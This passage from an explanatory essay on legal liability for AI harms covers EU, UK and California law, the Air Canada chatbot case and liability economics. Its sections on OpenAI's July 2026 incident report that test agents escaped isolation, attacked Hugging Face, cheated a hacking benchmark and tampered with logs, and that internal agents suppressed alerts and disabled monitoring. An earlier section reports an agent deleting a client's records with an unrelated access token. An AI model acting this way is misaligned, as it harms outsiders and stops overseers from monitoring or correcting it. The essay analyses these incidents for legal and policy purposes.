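Both arguments are strong when a small firm has to accept standard terms, but weaker when the deployer is a large bank that can negotiate or when the deployer made the mistake itself. The bookkeeping firm, for example, left files unprotected, and the software company couldn't see which ones.

### When safety duties move to another company

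Article 25 of the EU's AI Act can move safety duties from one company to another. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk

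The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, that help has included supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider does not have these obligations if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough, so suppliers of general-purpose systems have a good reason to include one.

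Article 25 changes nothing for the joinery because bookkeeping isn't a high-risk use. If the bookkeeping firm started using the same agent to rank job applicants, it would become a provider and owe all the duties for high-risk systems once they take effect.

Other changes are harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants for shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the software to choose employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether it would be one if the department only lowered the score needed to reach the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings. Much depends on which changes the vendor anticipated in its original conformity assessment.

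Schnurr also describes a hospital where one vendor's software scores each patient's surgical risk, and another vendor's alarm uses that score to set how closely it monitors the patient. An update could make the scores more accurate but cause the alarm to miss someone whose condition is getting worse. This could happen even if neither system had undergone a substantial modification. Schnurr also considers Article 25 a poor fit for autonomous agents. For example, an office assistant might start screening job candidates without anyone having decided to change its purpose.

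Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Even above the threshold, the company only has to document its own changes. This spares thousands of small companies a lot of paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of danger, because someone can use a tiny fraction of that amount to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

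Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must make sure that a model still complies after a smaller modification. The original developer's documentation may no longer describe the model, and the company that changed it may have no duty to update the documentation. Liability doesn't depend on the threshold for those duties. Under the EU's product liability directive, a company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can be liable as its manufacturer.

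### Strangers with open-weight models

Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model. Suppose a stranger removes a model's safeguards and uses it to cheat a pensioner out of her savings. The stranger is liable but may be anonymous or abroad, so the pensioner would want to know whether she can sue the developer.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, considered this kind of misuse in a legal statement published in July 2026. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how existing law applies to harm that nobody caused deliberately. The Taskforce's statement doesn't bind judges, but Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that courts have cited the Taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets and digital securities.

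The Taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous", or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce as adding that "the more general purpose the AI in question, the more extreme the circumstances" must be for the developer to be liable. The pensioner would therefore probably lose.

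The Taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some customers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* questions the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do much more widespread damage. A knife manufacturer also can't stop its knives from being used to stab people, whereas a developer can at least try to build safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model loses control of it after release, so a court would have to judge whether releasing the model at all was careless. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in British regulation.

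### Deployers that can't inspect the model

The Taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, using a company's AI tool to diagnose patients. English law gives the trust a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, which means it can't pass responsibility for their safety to a supplier. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. It could then seek a contribution from the tool's developer under a 1978 statute, or rely on an indemnity in its purchase contract. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises trusts to obtain such an indemnity.

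This works well for patients, who can sue one solvent defendant and leave the trust to argue with the supplier about the software. The bookkeeping firm probably owes the joinery only reasonable care. Although the firm can't inspect the language model, it can check the product's record, test the agent on copies of files and limit what the agent can delete.

The developer of a specialised tool can owe the patient a duty too. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the Taskforce's view that this may happen if the developer should have known that the tool made harmful errors which radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer is also more likely to have assumed a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman sees this as an odd incentive not to issue updates, but expects companies to keep issuing them because failing to fix a known risk could itself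 be careless.

A company that supplies only the general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable uses, or for uses that others have not tested enough. This leaves the company between the developer and the customer, such as the one that sold the bookkeeping firm its agent, in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle". It may have to compensate its customers for a fault in the model without being able to recover the money from the developer.

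If a developer should have kept a record of what went into its system and didn't, an English judge can treat the claimant's evidence more generously. Where several careless companies contributed to one injury, the claimant may only need to show that each made a "material contribution". Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" not to use this approach for AI. If each vendor had been careless, a patient harmed by the hospital's linked systems might then not have to prove that one vendor's mistake was decisive.

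The Taskforce identified a gap in British product liability law, which imposes strict liability for AI inside a physical product, such as a robot, but probably not for software alone. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this.

### Blaming the agent

Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a California lawsuit who "developed, modified, or used" an AI can't argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces the text of this rule, which comes from a 2025 law, AB 316.

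AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't create a new claim. The joinery would still have to prove that the software company was careless. The company could still argue that its carelessness didn't cause the loss, that the loss was unforeseeable, or that the bookkeeping firm was more at fault.

A company can't argue that the agent decided by itself to delete the records, but it can still make the very similar argument that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. The same evidence might support both arguments. Courts can distinguish them by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Accidental deletion has been foreseeable since the PocketOS case.

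The UK Taskforce similarly considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". It compares such an AI to a child, whose deliberate acts usually don't excuse the careless adult who made them possible.

Jurors may still want to blame the machine, as many of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did. If a court let them assign 20% of the fault to the agent under several liability, the joinery couldn't collect $200,000 of its damages, because the agent has no money. AB 316 lets defendants present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", but an AI system probably doesn't qualify because it has no legal personality.

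### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline later refused a partial refund.

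In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, that it had failed to take reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

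The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts. The airline also argued its case badly, since it didn't explain why it shouldn't be liable or produce the contract terms it relied on. Wong's *Chatbots duty of care* found no other authority directly on the question and noted that the tribunal explained little about the duty of care. But the result is sensible, because a customer can't know which parts of a company's website to distrust.

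In Moffatt, a customer recovered a purely financial loss because the customer had relied on careless information from a company. The joinery received no such information from the software company, so the case helps it very little. The tribunal also did not consider whether the chatbot's developer was liable. The UK Taskforce thinks a court would usually treat a chatbot's statements as those of the business using it, especially if the business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority.

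### A tool, an employee or a legal agent

If the law treats the bookkeeping firm's AI agent as a tool, like a forklift, the firm is liable only if it was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising it. The software company is liable if it designed the agent carelessly or, where software counts as a product, sold a defective one. If the agent wasn't defective and both companies took reasonable care, the joinery bears the loss.

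Employers, by contrast, are vicariously liable for their employees' negligence at work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents. The joinery could then win without identifying a careless human. A court would have to ask whether a human bookkeeper who did the same thing would have been negligent. It would also have to decide whether the employer was the firm, which gives the agent its orders, or the software company, which can change the agent's behaviour overnight.

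The UK Taskforce rejects this approach for English law because nobody can be vicariously liable for the acts of something that isn't a legal person. Even for human employees, an employer usually isn't liable for acts entirely outside the employee's job. A company might argue that the PocketOS agent went outside its job when it used an access token from an unrelated file.

In law, an "agent" is someone with authority to act for another person, called the principal, such as a buyer who signs contracts for a shop. The principal is bound by what the agent agrees to, even if the agent only appeared to have authority. Hoyle (2024) argues in a mailing-list comment, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, that Air Canada would have lost even if its chatbot had been a separate person, because the airline gave the chatbot apparent authority to answer customers by putting it on the website.

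Comparing the AI to a legal agent suits disputes over promises and purchases. If the bookkeeping firm's AI ordered 500 laptops, the seller might hold the firm to the order. The comparison is less useful to the joinery, which never relied on anything the AI told it. If a human buyer had exceeded their authority, the seller might also have been able to sue the buyer, but calling the AI a legal agent doesn't give the seller a second defendant.

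Treating AI as a tool is closest to current law, but it leaves some victims without compensation, and their number may grow as people supervise agents less. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the law further.

### Should an AI system be a legal person?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. The Commission did not propose such a law, and in 2020 the Parliament decided that AI systems did not need legal personality.

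Supporters of legal personhood for AI agents can point out that companies have no minds or bodies either, yet the law lets them own property and be sued. If the AI agent were a legal person, the joinery could sue it directly and collect from a fund or insurance policy in its name, without working out which company had been careless. The joinery could also sue the agent if it kept running after the companies behind it had closed.

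The main objection is that an agent owns only what somebody gives it. Suppose the software company put $50,000 in the agent's account, and the law made the agent alone responsible. The joinery would recover 5% of its loss, and the software company would lose $50,000 instead of being liable for $600,000.

Legislators could require the AI agent to carry enough insurance to cover the whole loss, but they could require the same of the software company or the bookkeeping firm. The joinery would then get the same money without a new kind of legal person. The case for legal personality is therefore weak as long as each agent can be traced to a company.

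### When a company or its officers commit a crime

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and it must be a human's. Someone who deliberately uses an AI agent to steal is as guilty as a burglar who uses a crowbar. But the bookkeeping firm's employee only wanted more space on a server. Unless someone knew that the agent was likely to destroy the records, prosecutors would struggle to find a crime.

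Recklessness is easier to prove than intent. Suppose a manager at a medical software company reads test results showing that its product sometimes recommends fatal doses, and releases it anyway. If a patient dies, prosecutors could argue that the manager knowingly took an unjustified risk, which can be enough for manslaughter. The charge would be much harder to prove if the manager had never received the results, so executives may prefer not to hear bad news. Staying uninformed is harder at frontier developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to keep the people responsible for systemic risks informed.

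The manager wouldn't need to have seen the answer that killed the patient. The UK Taskforce reached a similar conclusion about deceit, a civil wrong that requires someone to know a statement is false or not to care whether it is true. A person doesn't need to have reviewed the particular statement, but must have been sufficiently involved in setting the AI's objectives or deploying it. An executive who uses a sales chatbot knowing that it routinely makes false statements could meet that test.

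American federal law generally holds a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. English law traditionally held a company guilty only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was guilty, and in 2023 Parliament extended this to senior managers for economic crimes. These rules don't help prosecutors if none of the people involved had a guilty state of mind.

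Some offences don't require proof of a guilty mind. A British company can commit corporate manslaughter if the way its senior managers organised its work was a substantial part of a gross breach of duty that killed someone. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer commits a crime by failing to take reasonably practicable precautions, and so does a director whose neglect contributed to the failure. American food law punishes a responsible officer who had the power to prevent a violation and didn't. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president on this basis over rats in a warehouse, though he had delegated the cleaning to others. The frontier AI statutes in California, New York and Illinois contain no similar offence for unsafe models, and their fines are civil.

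The think tank interface draws lessons from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. While a car is driving itself, the person in charge of it isn't criminally liable for the way it drives, and responsibility passes to the manufacturer or software developer. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they need. Prosecutors can investigate that offence through emails and test reports, without having to prove any intent on the car's part.

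## Who answers when an experimental model attacks outsiders during testing?

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Several companies could share the blame when the bookkeeping firm's agent deleted the joinery's records, but here OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once. It had built the models, set the task and run the agents on its own computers. The main legal difficulty is that many AI safety duties start when a company releases a model, and OpenAI was still testing these.

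### The attack on Hugging Face

According to City & State PA (2026), OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased one, could hack. The agents were meant to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that California alleges in its lawsuit that about 1,200 agents took part in a shared message board, and that roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking some 17,600 actions. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. It announced the incident on 21 July.

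Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July, according to their report as reposted by beSpacific (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents developed a universal way of cheating on ExploitGym, the hacking test they had been set, in less than four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs.

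Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded in its report that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Either way, they were trying to cheat, and developers already knew that models sometimes do this.

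The investigators had only six days to study 1,200 agents, and OpenAI could redact their report. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Other developers have had the same problem as OpenAI. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies.

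### What California alleges

Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August to demand an explanation (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)), and Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law. Both are much older than AI, and neither depends on whether a company has released a product.

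The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while ignoring its own policies and continuing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer believed the statements, only that they were likely to mislead. OpenAI could reply that words like "robust" are too vague to be false, but that defense would be harder to make for a specific promise in its framework.

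Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and it deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models. Removing safeguards is a normal part of testing, because testers need to know what a model can do without them, but it makes it more important to isolate the test from outside systems.

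California's AB 316 should prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm, but that argument is hard to make for a company that was testing how well its models could hack.

The complaint cites OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the count might include both an agent that briefly opened a forbidden file and one that broke into a hospital. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of the full set of incidents. It also matters when OpenAI learned of them. If it knew about a dozen escapes before July, the attack on Hugging Face was plainly foreseeable. If its staff found most of the 80 by searching old logs afterwards, the number is better evidence of poor monitoring than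 of what the company knew. The complaint says that OpenAI and others identified several similar attacks only after the one on Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of trouble in the preceding weeks, though ignoring them would be considerably worse than missing them.

### What the state wants

California is asking for an injunction, the surrender of profits, an end to the alleged nuisance, and a civil penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation:

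- 80 losses of control × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000
- 17,600 actions against Hugging Face × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $88 million

A court could instead set penalties by counting misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a figure based mostly on the number of individual pieces of marketing. Making OpenAI surrender profits may bring in less, since an unreleased model has not earned any. The state would have to connect OpenAI's income to its alleged deception or its risky testing.

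The injunction could matter more to OpenAI than the money, because a judge could order changes to how it tests models. OpenAI has already shown that it can stop work briefly. It paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October, according to the complaint.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office, which Bonta disputes. California gives defendants 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due in early December.

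Pusateri's point about other labs is a fair objection to Bonta's choice of whom to sue, but it is a poor defence because a whole industry can be careless, as the tugboat case showed. If every major lab had noticed the problem, it is also harder for any of them to call it unforeseeable.

### Public nuisance and its mixed record

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. In California, the interference must be substantial and affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. The usual remedy is abatement, which means removing the nuisance or paying for its removal. Officials have used the doctrine against polluters for centuries, and more recently against companies whose products harmed large numbers of people.

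| Lawsuit | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Rhode Island against makers of lead paint | The state's highest court overturned the state's victory in 2008, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children |
| California counties and cities against makers of lead paint | An appeals court upheld liability in 2017 because the companies had promoted the paint for homes while knowing the danger; they settled for $305 million |
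| Oklahoma against Johnson & Johnson over opioids | A judge ordered the company to pay $465 million, but the state's highest court reversed this in 2021 |
| San Francisco against Walgreens over opioids | A federal judge found the pharmacy chain liable in 2022, and it settled for $230 million |

Courts that rejected these claims often reasoned that the defendant had sold a lawful product and could not control it after the sale. OpenAI had not sold the experimental models, and the agents were running on its own computers. Its position is closer to that of a factory that leaks chemicals into a river than to that of a paint company. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 also includes a nuisance claim, but it concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells to the public (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)).

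California may have more trouble proving that the attack interfered with a public right. The agents broke into one company, which could sue for its own losses. Bonta argues that the next escape puts anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer at risk. He must also show a continuing danger, because a court can't abate an attack that ended in July. The later discoveries and the 80 incidents help him show that, even if they don't prove what OpenAI knew in advance.

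OpenAI could also object that a judge would be writing safety rules that the legislature chose not to write, since SB 53 contains no general duty of care. That is a reasonable concern about a detailed order. But SB 53 leaves existing legal duties in place, and the legislature didn't exempt AI developers from nuisance law.

A legal nonprofit has brought a separate lawsuit under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The law generally punishes someone who "knowingly" enters a computer system without permission, so the nonprofit has to identify a person or company that acted knowingly, and AB 316 doesn't establish that knowledge.

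### Did OpenAI have to report the attack under SB 53?

Apart from Bonta's claims, California's frontier AI law requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents." On the public facts, the attack doesn't fit three of them.

| Kind of incident | What fits | What is missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | No public account says that OpenAI's weights left the company | Death or bodily injury is missing too |
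| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the listed dangers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of its agents for days | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | The agents tried to trick the scoring system and alter logs, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception | Whether scoring systems and logs are "controls or monitoring", and whether the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk |

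The deception category plausibly applies. OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test is different from evading supervision, because a scoring system measures an agent's ability and doesn't restrain it. Tampering with logs is harder to explain away, because staff use logs to find out what happened. The fact that hundreds of agents coordinated in a real attack is also good evidence of increased risk, though a company that wanted to avoid reporting would have an arguable case against that.

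A later discovery may fit better. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents were attacking the monitoring itself, and nobody had designed a test to make them do it. The state would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk.

Bonta might have an easier SB 53 case over OpenAI's framework, because the law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If the promise of continuous monitoring was part of that framework and OpenAI broke it, the state could seek up to $1 million for the violation, even though nobody was hurt. The Unfair Competition Law has a much smaller penalty per violation, but the state may be able to count many more violations.

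### The European inquiry

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the European Commission was talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. It later sent them formal requests for information and wanted to know whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc reports that the decision to open a formal investigation could slip to January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

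The companies' best defence is Article 2(8) of the AI Act. As Apollo Research quotes it, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore clearly doesn't cover testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped. The Act is product legislation and focuses on when a company puts something on the market, which nobody chose to do with these agents.

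The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that providers must control systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Two provisions support this reading, because they would make little sense if the Act's duties began only at release. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Article 52 can require a company to notify the Commission about a model before training has finished.

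An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower version of this reading, saying that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Officials compare this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for such a rule, but Article 2(8) doesn't contain one. The article's exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, so an accidental escape doesn't qualify.

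The strength of the Commission's case may depend on whether and when OpenAI released the model. The exemption covers only work done before release, so it would not protect tests of GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU. If OpenAI released the more capable model later, the Commission could ask whether it had properly assessed the risks during development. The Commission's case would be weakest for a model that never reached the market. Restricting or recalling such a model would also achieve little, since nobody outside the company could use it.

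In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a report that the AI Act required. The Commission could not fine anyone in May, so no court has had occasion to decide whether the Act did require a report. According to Bot Mutiny, the Act's scientific panel has warned that many more incidents may be going unreported.

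### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning stricter control of AI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

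The delay exposes a gap in reporting laws. Australia's privacy law requires an organisation to report a serious breach of the personal data it holds, but a health agency can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and the law doesn't require the intruder to report it. SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report either, because the breach injured nobody. When SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice does require a report, it goes to officials in California or Brussels, who may not know that a computer in Canberra needs attention.

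A duty to warn the owner of the affected system would be easy to comply with and would let the owner check what the agent had read or changed. The duty would have to start when the developer discovers the intrusion, so it would work only if the developer was monitoring the agent. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems itself, but a government agency with weaker security might have taken even longer than Australia did to find out.

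### Safety duties before release

Product law can sensibly begin with the sale for goods like kettles, which can't hurt customers before then, but an AI agent can harm strangers from the developer's own computers while it is still being tested. The test version may also be more dangerous than the released version, because the developer has removed its safeguards or has not yet added them.

California's law partly reflects this, since some of its duties extend to models that a large developer uses only internally. But the developer writes its own framework, and it doesn't have to report most escapes unless someone is injured. The EU's product liability directive helps even less with a model still in testing, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market. Hugging Face could not use the directive anyway, because it is a company.

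There is good reason to protect research, because developers find dangerous abilities by testing for them, and a company that faced heavy duties whenever it tested a model might test less. But a law can control how a company contains an experiment without restricting what it studies. Laboratories may work with dangerous viruses if they have suitable containment, and inspectors check the building whether or not anything is on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the safety problems. That restriction would apply during the test, whereas California's nuisance claim could begin only after the agents had attacked someone.

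## Does the prospect of paying damages make developers careful enough?

The prospect of losing a lawsuit gives a company a reason to take precautions before anyone is hurt. The best-known American rule for how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In 1944 a barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been watching it was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss. Lawyers call this the Hand formula. If a precaution would make an accident less likely without ruling it out, its cost is compared only with the reduction in the expected loss.

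Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on better containment for its experimental models, and this would cut the chance of a $10 billion loss to outsiders from 3% to 2%:

1% × $10 billion = $100 million

The precaution costs $50 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, so omitting it is careless. If it cost $120 million, the developer could omit it under the Hand formula but not under Britain's stricter ALARP test.

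Nobody knows the real percentages for a frontier model. If better containment cut the risk by only 0.3 percentage points, it would prevent $30 million of expected harm, and the developer could reasonably leave it out. Jurors seldom do this arithmetic. They decide what a reasonable company would have done, and the formula is mostly a way to explain that decision.

### When the company can't pay

The prospect of paying damages may not make a developer careful enough if an accident could cause more harm than the company can pay for. Suppose a $50 million precaution would lower the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, reducing expected harm by $100 million. A company with $2 billion in assets can pay at most $2 billion, so even if it were liable for every accident it caused, the precaution would reduce its expected payments by only $20 million. It may therefore decline to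 spend the $50 million.

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, adds a second weakness, which is that victims may never sue. In the model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to minimise:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, *q* is the chance that the victims sue, *h* is the harm and *y* is the company's assets. The last term means the company pays for the harm or gives up everything it owns, whichever is less. If victims sue only half the time, the $2 billion company saves $10 million by taking the precaution. A company that could pay the full $10 billion saves $50 million, which is what the precaution costs.

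Courts can make up for victims who don't sue by raising damages in the cases that are brought. If victims sue half the time, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) recommends doubling what the company pays when they do. Raising damages doesn't work on a company that has already run out of money.

The largest developers have far more than $2 billion. The newsletter Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was about to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion. Such a company could survive a $10 billion judgment and has good reason to avoid one. But its valuation isn't cash, and much of it could vanish after a disaster. A $1 trillion loss is more than any developer could pay, and a start-up with a powerful model and few assets could be unable to pay for a much smaller one.

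### Evidence from roads, hospitals and oil wells

Researchers can't yet measure how lawsuits affect AI developers, but they have measured the effect of lawsuits in other fields, with mixed results. Some American states adopted "no-fault" car insurance, which pays injured people through their own insurers and limits their right to sue careless drivers. In a 2004 study of the states from 1970 to 1998, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated that these laws had increased traffic deaths by about 6%.

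In medicine, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually rose after five states capped some malpractice damages. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied patients on active military duty, who can't sue over their treatment in military hospitals. Hospital spending on them was about 5% lower, with no measurable harm to their health. So some of the extra care doctors provide under threat of a lawsuit may be wasted.

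A 1994 federal law ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft once they were more than 18 years old. Surprisingly, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely when an aircraft passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer sue the manufacturer. Businesses that use AI agents might likewise supervise them more closely if they couldn't recover their losses from the developer, but bystanders can't reduce the danger this way.

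The study most relevant to the problem of the $2 billion company concerns oil and gas wells in Texas. The state began requiring producers to post a financial guarantee against the cost of environmental damage. Judson Boomhower reported in 2019 that about 5% of producers left the market almost immediately, mostly small companies with worse environmental records, and that pollution fell sharply. The largest producers, which already had enough to lose, didn't change their output.

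These studies are strong evidence that liability has some effect. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because companies and insurers can learn from common accidents like car crashes and leaking wells, while an AI disaster may have no precedent.

### Liability or regulation

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules. Applied to AI, they point in different directions:

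| Consideration | Why it matters | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Liability lets the company choose its precautions, which helps if it knows more than officials do | Developers know more about their models, but governments know more about likely attackers |
| Ability to pay | Liability can't take more than the company has | Liability suits ordinary injuries, and regulation suits catastrophes |
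| Chance of a lawsuit | A company can ignore harm that nobody traces to it | A business can usually trace deleted records to an agent, but a fraud victim may never learn which model the fraudster used |
| Administrative cost | Courts cost nothing until there is harm, while regulators cost money every year | Lawsuits are expensive, and there are few frontier developers to supervise |

Shavell cites estimates that delivering each dollar a victim receives costs a dollar or more in legal and other expenses. Ordinary insurance would compensate victims more cheaply, so the expense of lawsuits is worthwhile only if they also prevent harm.

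Regulation has its own weakness in Shavell's model, because officials can't see how dangerous each company is and have to set one standard for all. If they require every frontier developer to spend $30 million on containment, that may be too much for a company whose models are poor at hacking and too little for one whose models are excellent at it. The threat of a lawsuit gives the second company a reason to spend more than the minimum. Officials can then set the minimum lower than they would without lawsuits, which spares the first company some needless expense.

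Shavell therefore finds it generally best to use both safety rules and liability. The exception is when companies have so little money, or so little chance of being sued, that none would do more than the rules require. The threat of lawsuits then doesn't make them any more careful, so the rules have to be as strict as they would be without liability.

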